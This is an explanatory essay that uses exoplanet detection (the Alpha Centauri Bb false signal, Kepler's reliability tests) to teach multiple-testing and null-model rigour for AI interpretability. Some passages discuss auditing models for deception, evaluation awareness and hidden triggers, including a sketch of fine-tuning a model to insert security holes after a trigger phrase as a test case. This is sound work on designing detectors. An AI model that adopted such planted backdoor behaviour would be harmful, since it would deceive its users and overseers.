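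Averaging over the prior range penalizes searching. Suppose a sine wave with the best period and amplitude makes the data a million times more probable than noise alone does. If only one ten-thousandth of the prior range fits that well, and the rest fits no better than noise, the Bayes factor is only about 100.

Astronomers typically claim a planet when the Bayes factor exceeds 150, according to *Improving exoplanet detection capabilities with the false inclusion probability* (Hara, Unger and colleagues, 2021). That threshold works reasonably well in practice, but it doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. If the odds of a planet were 1 to 100 before the observations, a Bayes factor of 150 raises them to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. Hara and Ford suggest that important discoveries should require final odds of at least 1,000 to 1.

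A Bayes factor can also favour an extra planet without settling its period. Hara and colleagues therefore proposed the false inclusion probability, the probability that no planet has a period in a stated interval. Suppose an analysis gives a 2% probability to no planets, 70% to one and 28% to two. If 90% of the one-planet solutions and 95% of the two-planet solutions include a period between 36 and 38 days, the probability of a planet there is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.95, or about 90%. The false inclusion probability is about 10%, although the star almost certainly has at least one planet. *A continuous multiple hypothesis testing framework for optimal exoplanet detection* (2022) treats the search as many simultaneous tests and looks for the procedure that misses the fewest planets for a given tolerance of false ones. Hara and Ford report that this procedure uses the false inclusion probability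 as its detection criterion.

Computing the evidence is hard because the integral may run over a dozen or more unknowns. Nelson, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the Bayesian Evidence for a Planet in Radial Velocity Data*, gave several teams the same six artificial datasets, each with 200 velocities and two planets. The teams also received the same noise model and priors, so in principle they should all have found the same numbers. The spread between their estimates of the evidence grew quickly with the number of planets in the model:

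| Planets in the model | Factor by which estimates differed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3 |
| 1 | About 10 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | More than 10,000 |

Hara and Ford round the two-planet figure to about 100, enough to turn a Bayes factor of 15 into one of 1,500. Most methods' own error estimates were also much too small, though running the same method several times gave more realistic ones. The result is less serious for actual decisions, which depend on ratios of evidences, because the two main families of numerical methods reached similar conclusions about the ratios. But the data were artificial, and the teams knew the correct noise model, which they would not know for a real star.

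Even an exactly computed Bayes factor compares only the models included in the analysis. Suppose a star's rotation causes a slowly changing 42-day signal, and the two models are white noise and white noise plus a planet. Both are wrong, but the planet model fits better because it includes a 42-day period. If it makes each observation 5% more probable on average, the Bayes factor is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, after 200 observations and about 300 million after 400. More data makes the wrong answer look more certain, which was the danger with HD 26965. The false inclusion probability has the same weakness, since it is the actual probability of a false inclusion only if the noise model and priors are right.

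### Sixteen thousand features

Suppose a researcher has a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features and wants to know which of them relate to deception. She tests whether each one is more active on deceptive answers than on honest ones, and keeps those with p below 0.001. If none of the features has anything to do with deception, about 16 will still pass. When she reads the inputs on which those 16 are most active, she will probably think of a plausible story for some of them.

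The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false feature below 5%, she would require p below 0.05/16,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. This works whether or not the features are independent, but it misses many real features with weaker effects. (A false alarm probability gives astronomers the same kind of protection, because it covers every period in the search.)

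Another approach is to accept some false features and control their share of the list, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a target of 10%, she sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.10/16,000. She finds the largest k whose p-value is under that limit and keeps the first k features. Suppose the last p-value to pass is the hundredth, at 0.0006, which is under its limit of 0.000625. Chance alone would put about 10 of 16,000 p-values below 0.0006, so about 10 of the 100 features she keeps are probably false.

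That tradeoff is sensible for a list of features to investigate further, but too lenient for a claim about one feature that could decide whether a company releases a model.

### The dead salmon

The standard warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

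They then tested each of the scan's 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the image, for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

The salmon scan produced 16 false voxels, whereas independent tests would have produced about 8. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and the software also smooths the image, so false voxels tend to come in clumps. The salmon's voxels had also passed a rule that ignored clusters of fewer than three, which many researchers would have found reassuring.

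The experiment addressed a problem in actual research, where some brain-imaging studies did not correct for multiple tests. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many papers from 2008 had made the correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 (74%) had, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had. Some researchers had corrected only certain comparisons, depending on the results.

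Méloux and colleagues repeated the demonstration on their random-weight BERT. They tested many components in every layer for correlation with the reviews' sentiment, and some were correlated at p below 0.05. They regard this as the easy case, because a standard correction should remove such results.

### Searches that the paper doesn't mention

A correction works only if the researcher counts every test she ran, including those beyond the 16,000 features. Suppose she also looked at 12 layers, tried 5 wordings of the prompts and 3 random seeds, and considered 4 thresholds for calling a feature active. That makes 720 versions of the search and 11.5 million comparisons, of which about 11,500 would pass at p below 0.001 by chance. Many versions nearly repeat one another, so the effective number of independent comparisons is smaller. But correcting for 16,000 tests is still too little if she publishes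 only the best layer, wording, seed and threshold.

A researcher who checks her results after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials, and stops when they look good, is also searching. An ordinary 95% confidence interval allows for only one check. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts intervals that stay valid however often she checks. In the simplest version, the n-th trial gets a share 6/(π²n²) of the permitted error. If the total is 5%, the first trial gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5%.

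Asiaee tried the method on circuits, which are sets of a model's components that supposedly produce some behaviour together. With a more efficient version of the intervals, about 100 to 120 trials were enough to show that each of five circuits in GPT-2 Small, an old language model, restored at least 90% of the behaviour. Asiaee also recommends a Bonferroni correction when a researcher picks the best of many circuits, though neither the correction nor the intervals help if the score measures the wrong thing.

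*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much the unreported choices can matter. The behaviour was again from GPT-2 Small, which can work out that if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the recipient is Mary. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst must make to find the circuit responsible, took the options for each from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each one into a short statement about its size and location.

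Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that a large circuit lies in the early layers, and the next most common was that a small one lies in the late layers. An analyst who preferred either answer could have reached it with defensible settings.

The 73% is probably too high as a general figure, because part of it comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%. That figure may be too low, since it includes very large circuits, for which only one statement was possible. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, statements disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time, depending on the size. The measure of a circuit's performance mattered most, and changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so repeating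 an experiment with five seeds tests one of the less important choices. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, so the numbers for a modern model could be quite different.

### Error control in interpretability

An early proposal to treat interpretation as multiple testing first appeared in 2019. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, wanted to know which parts of an input affect a model's output. Their method replaces one part with a plausible alternative, runs the model again, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

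p = (1 + number of replacements with an output at least as extreme as the original) / (K + 1)

They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the parts. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1), strict thresholds require thousands of runs for every part, as low false alarm probabilities do in astronomy. Burns and colleagues therefore offer a faster test with one replacement per part, though its guarantee strictly holds only if the parts are independent.

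The fast test was run on a photograph of two impalas. Replacing the animal on the right reduced the model's probability for "impala" from 90% to 31%, while replacing the one on the left hardly changed it. LIME, a popular explanation method, selected only the animal on the left. Either choice would have looked reasonable to a person.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, brought error control to features inside a model. The method gives every feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives the real features and the copies together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore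 an estimate of how many useless ones have scores above t. For a 10% false discovery rate, Enkhbayar used the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.10

Enkhbayar tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Of 512 features, 129 passed.

A strict test also rejects real features, so Enkhbayar is wrong to infer that the other 75% carry no information about sentiment. The copies also rely on activations following a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. A larger problem for anyone looking for hidden behaviours is that Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. A feature that responds only to a rare trigger would probably have been dropped before the test.

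Correcting for multiple tests limits false correlations, but a feature that passes a corrected test can still have very little effect on a model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and examined their effects on 1,755 others. In one example, a model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. This example is only an illustration, because Guo and colleagues chose it by a rule they set after their main analyses. They also prove that, in general, a correlation between a feature and an output need not determine the effect of changing the feature.

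These methods are not yet routine. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists multiple testing for circuits as something statisticians could develop.

### Held-out data and preregistration

A researcher who can't count her searches can split the data before she starts. She can search one part however she likes, as long as she then tests her shortlist on the unseen part. If her shortlist is 16 chance features, on average 0.8 of them will pass again at p < 0.05, and she has to correct for only 16 tests.

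Held-out data also give fairer estimates of how strong an effect is. The top features in a large search usually rank highly partly through luck, so their effects look too large in the data used to select them. The protection weakens if the researcher returns to the held-out data after every failure, because those data then become part of the search. Holding out data also doesn't protect against a confound that both sets of data share, such as the multiple-choice format of benchmark prompts.

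Astronomers rarely have enough observations to set half of them aside, but they can collect more. Hara and Ford describe a check in which astronomers recompute the periodogram after each new observation. A peak should grow steadily if a planet causes it, but isn't expected to if it arose by chance. Researchers who study AI models can get new data more easily, since they can usually write or generate new prompts within hours.

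Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. This fixes the number of planned tests and lets readers see which analyses were added later. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, and auditors could do the same before they screen model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Researchers can still explore, but an unplanned finding counts only as a candidate until somebody tests it on new data.

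Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the thresholds and drafting abstracts for both possible outcomes before the main run. One prediction was that the statements about circuits would disagree more than the circuits' actual answers did. The overall gap was 33 percentage points, above the required 10, but when circuits of equal size were compared, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both the planned result and the breakdown that undermines it. Preregistration prevented Mahale from quietly replacing the overall gap with another measure, though it did not make the overall gap a good one.

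## Testing the method on data that contain no signal

Correcting for the number of searches protects a researcher against noise that happens to look like a signal, but it doesn't help if her analysis creates a signal. She can check for this by running the whole analysis on data known to contain no signal and seeing whether one appears anyway. Alpha Centauri Bb, a planet that astronomers announced in 2012, passed several other checks before it failed this one.

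### The planet at Alpha Centauri B

Alpha Centauri B is a quiet orange star 1.3 parsecs (about 4.4 light-years) away, in the star system closest to the Sun. In *An Earth mass planet orbiting Alpha Centauri B*, Dumusque, Pepe and colleagues (2012) reported that a planet of at least 1.13 Earth masses orbits the star every 3.236 days. It would have been the nearest known exoplanet and the lightest known around a Sun-like star.

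The evidence came from 459 velocities that the HARPS spectrograph in Chile recorded between February 2008 and July 2011. The signal had a semi-amplitude of 0.51 metres per second, less than the error of a single HARPS measurement (about 0.8). A signal that small can still be detectable, because averaging many measurements reduces the error. With N measurements that scatter by σ, the uncertainty on a sine wave's amplitude is roughly σ × √(2/N). For 459 measurements with a scatter of 1.2 metres per second, that is about 0.08 metres per second.

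The star's other motions were far larger, so Dumusque and colleagues first had to remove them. Their model of the star had 23 free parameters:

- Three described a smooth curve for the pull of the companion star, Alpha Centauri A, which changed the velocity by hundreds of metres per second.
- One described the magnetic cycle, by scaling a smoothed record of the star's calcium emission.
- Nineteen described the star's rotation, as sine waves at its period of about 38 days and at simple fractions of it. These had separate values for each of the four observing seasons.

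Dumusque and colleagues subtracted the fitted model from the velocities and searched the residuals. The highest peak was at 3.236 days, with a false alarm probability of 0.02%. The signal also kept the same timing in all four seasons, as a planet's should. They recognised that the subtraction might have introduced the signal, ran simulations to check, and concluded that it had not.

Hatzes (2013), in *Radial Velocity Detection of Earth-mass Planets in the Presence of Activity Noise*, removed the star's activity from the same velocities in several other ways, and the signal's significance varied by a factor of 100:

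| How Hatzes removed the activity | False alarm probability |
|---|---|
| Sine waves fitted to all seasons together | 0.4% |
| Sine waves fitted to each season separately | 7% |
| Smooth curves fitted to short stretches | 40% |
| The same, with four stretches fitted differently | 0.5% |

A real planet's signal should have depended less on the method of analysis. When Hatzes added an artificial planetary signal of the claimed size, all three main methods detected it with a false alarm probability below 0.05%. Much of the difference between the last two rows came from a stretch of about three weeks that contained a tenth of the data.

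Hatzes also simulated pure white noise at the real observing times. Among periods between 2.85 and 3.8 days, the strongest peaks clustered around 3.22 days, suspiciously close to the planet's period. White noise is not concentrated at any particular period, so the clustering must have come from the observing times. Hatzes thought the planet's signal could well be a noise peak, but could not prove it.

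### The window function

Astronomers call the pattern of observing times the window function. They can search it for periods, just as they search the velocities. One way is to represent each observing time t by an arrow of length one, which points in a direction given by how far through a trial period P the observation fell. The average of the N arrows has length

W(P) = |Σ exp(2πi t/P)| / N

W is close to zero when the observations are spread evenly through the period, because the arrows cancel, and it approaches one when they bunch together in one part of the period. Telescopes work at night, so W is always large at a period of one day.

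These rhythms affect the velocities because a periodogram compares sine waves with the data only at the observing times, when a fast wave can look like a slow one. This is why the discoverers' periodogram had a second peak at 0.762 days. A wave with that period completes 1.31 cycles a day, and one with a period of 3.236 days completes 0.31. Because they differ by one cycle a day, the two are almost impossible to tell apart from one observatory. In the same way, a wave whose period matches a rhythm in the observing times can fit part of a slow drift, even though the drift does not repeat.

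Because the velocity of Alpha Centauri B drifts a lot under the influence of its companion, Rajpaul, Aigrain and Roberts (2015) examined the window function closely in *Ghost in the time series*. Apart from the expected cluster near one day, its strongest peak at periods up to about two weeks was at 3.249 days, within 20 minutes of the planet's period. Another peak was at 3.236 days. They also generated 10,000 random smooth curves and sampled them at the 459 observing times. In every sampled curve, the strongest period between about 1.1 and 13.5 days was 3.249 days.

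The drift also accounted for the signal in the raw velocities. On its own, the smooth curve fitted to the companion's pull had 99.3% as much power near 3.25 days as the complete data. A perfect fit would have removed that power along with the drift, but even a small error would leave some of it in the residuals.

This leftover pattern would normally have gone unnoticed, because the 3.24-day peaks in the window function itself had false alarm probabilities above 99%. But the window function's three strongest peaks between one day and about three months happened to match the star's rotation period or half of it. When Dumusque and colleagues removed the rotation, they also removed these larger peaks, and the 3.24-day pattern stood out more clearly in what was left.

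A periodogram measures power relative to the remaining scatter, so a pattern can become more significant without growing. If a wave accounts for 2% of the scatter and an astronomer removes another 80%, the wave then accounts for 10% of what remains. Rajpaul and colleagues showed this effect by removing four sine waves, near the rotation period and half that period, from the window function. The 3.24-day peak then passed the three-sigma threshold, which corresponds to a false-alarm probability of about 0.3%.

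### Finding the planet in planet-free data

To test this explanation, Rajpaul and colleagues made artificial velocities with no planetary signal. They kept the real observing times and took the companion's pull and the magnetic cycle from the original model. For the star's rotation, they used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, fitted jointly to the real velocities and activity indicators. It imitated the way the star's activity repeats and evolves. They confirmed that it contained no signal near 3.24 days. They then added white noise and analysed the artificial velocities with the original 23-parameter model.

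| | Real velocities | Planet-free velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3.2357 days | 3.2358 days |
| Semi-amplitude | 0.51 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| False alarm probability | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Bayes factor in favour of a planet | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |

They repeated the test ten times with different noise, different rotation signals and slightly different parameters. A significant signal appeared at the same period every time, with a semi-amplitude between 0.33 and 0.53 metres per second.

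The 2012 signal is no longer evidence for a planet around Alpha Centauri B, because the same analysis produces that signal whether or not the planet exists. A small planet could still orbit the star, even with a period near 3.24 days.

Toulis and Bean (2021), in *Randomization Inference of Periodicity in Unequally Spaced Time Series*, reached a similar conclusion using a method that identifies which periods the data can rule out. It recovered the right period precisely for the confirmed planets they tried, but for Alpha Centauri B it could not reject several rival periods even at the 5% level. They suggest adding some randomness to the observing times, which would weaken the periodic patterns in the window function.

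### Why the other checks passed

The signal had looked good by most of the standards described so far. Its false alarm probability was low, its timing was stable, and its Bayes factor was very large. Rajpaul and colleagues also found that the evidence for the planet model grew steadily as they added observations. An artefact could also produce these results, because the observing times and the smooth drift are fixed, just as an orbit is.

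Rajpaul and colleagues describe the discoverers' own simulations as bootstrap tests. The usual bootstrap test shuffles the residuals among the observing dates instead of drawing random velocities. Sulis and colleagues assume that the 0.02% figure came from such a test. But the astronomer subtracts the star's signals before shuffling, and the shuffling destroys any pattern that the subtraction left in the residuals. The test therefore counts that pattern as evidence for a planet.

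Simulating the complete velocities isn't enough either if the astronomer fits the same model that generated the simulated star. A model can fit its own output almost perfectly, leaving only white noise, so Rajpaul and colleagues used a different model for the rotation.

Sulis and colleagues later measured how much the choice of stellar model matters. When they used the same model to simulate the star and to analyse the data, 0.62% of the planet-free runs had a peak as high as the real one. When they simulated the rotation with a Gaussian process but analysed it with the 2012 model, the share rose to 62%. The number of runs whose highest peak fell at the 3.2-day period also rose, from 2 to 2,504. The Gaussian process is not exactly right either, so 62% is not the true false alarm probability, but a detection that depends this heavily on a perfect model of the star is weak.

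A null model therefore has to pass through the whole analysis, including every step the researcher adjusted to fit the real data. It should also differ from the model used in the analysis in roughly the ways the real world might.

### Kepler data turned upside down

The Kepler space telescope's planet search needed the same kind of test on a much larger scale. Kepler observed about 200,000 stars, and in the final search of its data the software flagged 32,534 repeating dips in brightness. A program called the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, wanted to know how many of those candidates came from noise. Because the sorting was automatic, they could run any data through the same process.

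Simulated white noise would have been a poor choice, since Kepler's noise was strange. The spacecraft rolled about every 90 days, so a star that fell on a faulty part of the detector came back to it once per orbit of the Sun, or every 372 days. Noise there could imitate a planet with a year almost as long as ours. Cosmic rays also caused sudden drops in sensitivity, and a few of these could line up by chance. Thompson and colleagues therefore kept the real noise and removed the planets from it in two ways:

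- Inversion flips each star's brightness record upside down. Transits become brief increases in brightness, which the software ignores because it looks only for dips. Noise that goes up as often as down still produces false dips.
- Scrambling rearranges the four years of data in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. Transits no longer recur at regular intervals, but noise within each year stays as it was.

Neither method reproduces every kind of false alarm. A cosmic-ray hit causes a drop, which inversion turns into a rise, so inverted data lack these false alarms. Scrambled data contain too few of the 372-day artefacts. Inversion also creates new oddities, such as the edges of upside-down eclipses, which the Robovetter rejects easily. Including them would have made the Robovetter look better than it was, so Thompson and colleagues excluded stars with known eclipses or possible planets. This left 28,735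 false alarms from the two methods together.

The Robovetter accepted 119 of these, or 0.4%, and rejected the other 99.6%. Thompson and colleagues call the share it rejects its effectiveness, E. If the real data contain the same mixture of false alarms, then for every E it rejected there, it accepted another 1 − E. The share of candidates that noise did not cause, which they call the reliability, is then

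reliability = 1 − (signals rejected / candidates accepted) × (1 − E)/E

In the real data the Robovetter rejected about 28,500 signals, which implies that it accepted about 118 false alarms. That is 3% of the 4,034 signals it accepted, so the reliability of the whole catalogue is 97%.

The average hides a large difference between kinds of planet:

| Candidates | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 97% |
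| Periods below 100 days | Over 98% |
| Weak signals, 200 to 500 days | About 37% |
| Weak signals, 200 to 500 days, Sun-like stars only | About 50% |

The Robovetter rejected almost as large a share of the false alarms among the weak, long-period signals, 98.8%. But the figures imply that it rejected about 50 signals in this range for every candidate it accepted, so the 1.2% of false alarms that passed were enough to make up about six in ten candidates. This range includes planets about as far from their stars as the Earth is from the Sun, and the orbit of the disputed Kepler-452b falls within it.

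The 37% figure is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues got 24% using inverted data alone and 51% using scrambled data alone. The Robovetter rejected 98.5% of the false alarms in the inverted data and 99.1% in the scrambled data, and this small difference doubled the estimate. They think the true value lies between the two. Publishing both estimates is more informative than choosing one, because the gap shows how much the result depends on the kind of noise.

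Users of the catalogue can also reduce the number of false planets by accepting that they will miss more real ones. The Robovetter gives each signal a score. Among weak, long-period signals, accepting only those with scores above 0.6 raises reliability to 85%, and about half of the real planets that the search software had flagged would still pass. These figures do not account for eclipsing stars that look like a planet, because such eclipses are not noise.

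### Networks that have learned nothing

For an AI model, the simplest null is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Anything a method finds in that network did not come from training.

Méloux and colleagues trace the idea back through several kinds of interpretability research. An influential early case was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps could still look plausible after randomising the network's weights. A map that outlines a dog looks convincing, but a method can copy that outline from the photograph without using anything the network has learned.

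Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) with random weights. The autoencoders still produced features that seemed interpretable, and automated interpretability measures did not distinguish them from features of trained models.

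A random network still converts the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the word "bridge" appears. The name "bridge feature" would then be correct and should score highly on a measure of how well the name predicts the activations, but the high score would not show that the network had learned about bridges.

Kepler's formula can be applied to such a comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that an automated test accepts 60% of the features from a trained network and 55% of those from a random one. The test's effectiveness is then 45%, and the reliability of the accepted features is 1 − (40/60) × (55/45), or about 19%. If the test accepted 60% from both, the reliability would be zero, so a 60% acceptance rate for the trained network means little without the rate for a random one. The calculation assumes that the trained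 network's uninteresting features resemble those of a random network.

### The random-network test

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. She then makes B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and scores each one the same way. As in Burns and colleagues' test, the p-value is the share of all B + 1 scores that are at least T.

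They tried this on BERT, the model from their salmon demonstration, with 20 random copies. In the first task, the probes had to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using 1,000 sentences. The trained model did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish it from the random networks at any layer, although it was beginning to outperform them in the later ones.

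A probe can read sentiment from a random network because the network's outputs still carry information about the words. If "terrible" always produces the same numbers, those numbers affect the sentence's average, and the probe can learn to associate that effect with bad reviews. The failed test therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so.

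The test also uses only 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and a layer can pass at the usual 5% level only if it beats every copy. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would lower the threshold to about 0.4%, and no layer could then pass without at least 239 copies.

Other tasks did separate trained networks from random ones. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from random networks, though the margin was smaller than the margin over guessing. Méloux and colleagues also tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the random versions. The problem with random baselines is therefore partly in how results are measured. Interpretability methods can detect what training has added, but popular scores often reflect mainly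 information that was already in the input.

The same caution applies to some methods that intervene on a network. Causal abstraction methods match parts of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm and test the match by changing activations. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to the deeper problem that the data often fit several incompatible explanations.

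They also call the removal of such artefacts a very low bar. A random network can't write a sentence or conceal an ability, so a better result on a trained network shows only that training made some difference. The probe for evaluation awareness that actually detects multiple-choice format would probably pass, because a trained model is likely to represent format better than a random one does. The equivalent in astronomy would be to test a planet search on white noise alone.

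### Features that the penalty creates

The way researchers train a tool can produce artefacts, as it did with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has a single strength on a given input but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, chat training seems to have created the feature. But Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that some features that seemed unique to a chat model were artefacts of the penalty used to train the crosscoder.

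A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both models represent a concept, with length 1 in the chat model and a smaller length b in the base model. Hold the feature's strength at 1. Training then picks the length x of the base direction that minimises

(b − x)² + λx

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty that keeps the description sparse. The best value is x = b − λ/2, or zero if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder gives the chat direction a length of 0.8. But if b is 0.15, it gives the base direction a length of zero, and a concept that both models share appears to belong only to the chat model.

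Running the crosscoder on two identical copies of a model would not reveal this problem, because every concept would have the same length in both. A better null test would compare the model with a copy in which the researcher has weakened some known concepts without removing them. Both versions would still contain those concepts, so any that the crosscoder assigned to only one would be an artefact.

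### Nulls that are harder to pass

Randomising all the weights is only one option. Méloux and colleagues also mention shuffling the labels. In the place-name experiment, they randomised the later layers but kept the model's embeddings, the learned numbers that represent each word before any processing. Researchers could go further by comparing the model with a trained one that lacks only the property in question.

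| Null | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its inputs | The activations are related to the label in some way |
| All weights random | The architecture and inputs | Training made a difference |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | What the model learned about single words | The later layers add something |
| Trained model without the property | Nearly everything else | The method responds to the property, or to something that always comes with it |

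The right null depends on the claim being tested. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomly rotating the activations. This would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because if R is the rotation, the probe's weights can be rotated to match, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, and its accuracy should stay the same. But rotation is a demanding test of the claim that individual neurons stand for individual concepts. It keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together, so if a method finds neurons that match concepts equally well afterwards, its result is no evidence about the original neurons.

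A trained model without the property is the closest equivalent of Rajpaul and colleagues' planet-free star. An auditor testing a method for finding hidden triggers could fine-tune one copy of a model to insert security holes after a certain phrase. She could then fine-tune a second copy on the same requests, including the phrase, but with sound code in every response. If her method flags both copies, it is probably responding to the fine-tuning or the phrase.

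Both copies must go through the complete audit, including the parts that rely on judgement. If the auditor picks the best of 12 layers for the suspect copy, she should also pick the best of 12 for the comparison copy. If a person or another model names the features, the auditor should hide which copy they came from.

The more realistic nulls may contain a real signal. A network with random weights has no hidden goals, but a trained model might have picked up the behaviour from its original training data without anyone noticing. The auditor would then count a correct detection as a false positive. Thompson and colleagues faced a similar risk with Kepler's scrambled data, where real transits could line up with noise, but they could reduce it by removing stars with known planets or eclipses. AI researchers have no comparable catalogue of hidden behaviours in trained models, so they would do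 well to report results for both a random network and a realistic comparison model.

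## Ruling out the alternative explanations of a signal

Planet-free data show how often noise is mistaken for a planet, but they don't cover dips caused by other stars. Two stars that eclipse each other also dim at regular intervals. Measuring the radial velocity would usually reveal such a pair, but most of Kepler's candidates orbit faint stars and are too light to move those stars measurably. For these candidates, astronomers list the other possible causes of the dip and calculate how probable each one is.

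### What imitates a transit

The main impostors are:

- **Grazing binaries.** One star clips the edge of another as it passes. A full eclipse might remove a third of the light, but a grazing one can remove 1%, as Jupiter would in crossing the Sun.
- **Very small stars.** Some are no larger than Jupiter, so they block the same amount of light as a giant planet.
- **Blended binaries.** An eclipsing pair sits so close to the target star on the sky that the telescope measures their light together. The pair may lie far behind the target or orbit it in a triple system.
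- **Instrument faults.** Kepler recorded a dip every 0.99 days in the light of one small red star. It probably came from a binary with a 1.99-day period elsewhere in the same column of the detector, whose signal leaked across as the camera read out the image.

Blending allows an ordinary binary to imitate a planet as small as the Earth, because the target's light dilutes the eclipse:

observed depth = depth of the binary's eclipse × the binary's share of the measured light

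Two identical stars whose orbit is seen exactly edge-on lose half their combined light in mid-eclipse. If they supply 0.02% of the light in the measurement, the dip is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 100 parts per million, which is close to the 84 parts per million the Earth blocks when it crosses the Sun. Such a binary is easy to miss in the target star's glare because it is 5,000 times fainter than everything else in the measurement.

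Several clues can reveal a binary, but they are weak in this case. Eclipses usually alternate between deep and shallow because the two stars differ, but identical stars produce identical eclipses, which look like a planet with half the binary's period. The eclipses are V-shaped, unlike a planet's nearly flat-bottomed transit, but noise can hide the shape of a dip this small. The centre of the measured light also moves away from the binary as the binary dims, but if the binary is 2 arcseconds from the target, the shift is only 0.0001 × 2 arcseconds, about a twenty-thousandth of the width of a Kepler pixel.

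Santerne, Moutou and colleagues (2015), in *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates*, measured how common the impostors are among giant candidates. They selected 129 candidates with dips between 0.4% and 3% and spent six years following them up with a spectrograph in France, also drawing on other teams' results. Only 45 were planets. Another 48 were undiluted binaries, 15 were blended binaries, and 3 were brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to shine as stars do. The remaining 18 showed no detectable motion. If these divide between planets and blended binaries in the same proportion as the rest, the false-positive rate is 54.6 ± 6.5%. (This is the share of candidates that are false, not the share of empty stars that produce one.)

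In 2013 François Fressin and colleagues had predicted a false positive rate of 17.7% for giant candidates. The two samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Santerne and colleagues point out that the prediction left out undiluted binaries because their V-shaped dips were considered easy to reject, although the catalogue still contained them. The measured rate probably doesn't apply to small planets, because grazing binaries rarely produce such shallow dips. Blended binaries can still be mistaken for small planets, and are harder to recognise.

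### How statistical validation works

Statistical validation means accepting a candidate as a planet because every listed alternative is improbable. Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False positive probabilities for all Kepler Objects of Interest*, did this for almost the whole Kepler catalogue with a program called vespa. For each explanation i it calculates

probability of i = (prior of i × fit of i) / (sum of prior × fit over all explanations)

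The prior is how common that arrangement of stars or planets is. The fit is how well the arrangement accounts for the dip's shape. Vespa finds both by simulation:

1. Describe the dip as a trapezoid with a depth, a duration and a steepness.
2. Simulate a large population of each kind of system, using what is known about the target star.
3. Discard simulated systems that other observations exclude, such as binaries with a second eclipse deep enough for Kepler to have seen.
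4. Compare the dips of the remaining systems with the real one.

An invented example shows how the numbers combine:

| Explanation | Prior | Fit, relative to the planet | Product, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Grazing binary | 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Background binary | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 | 4 |
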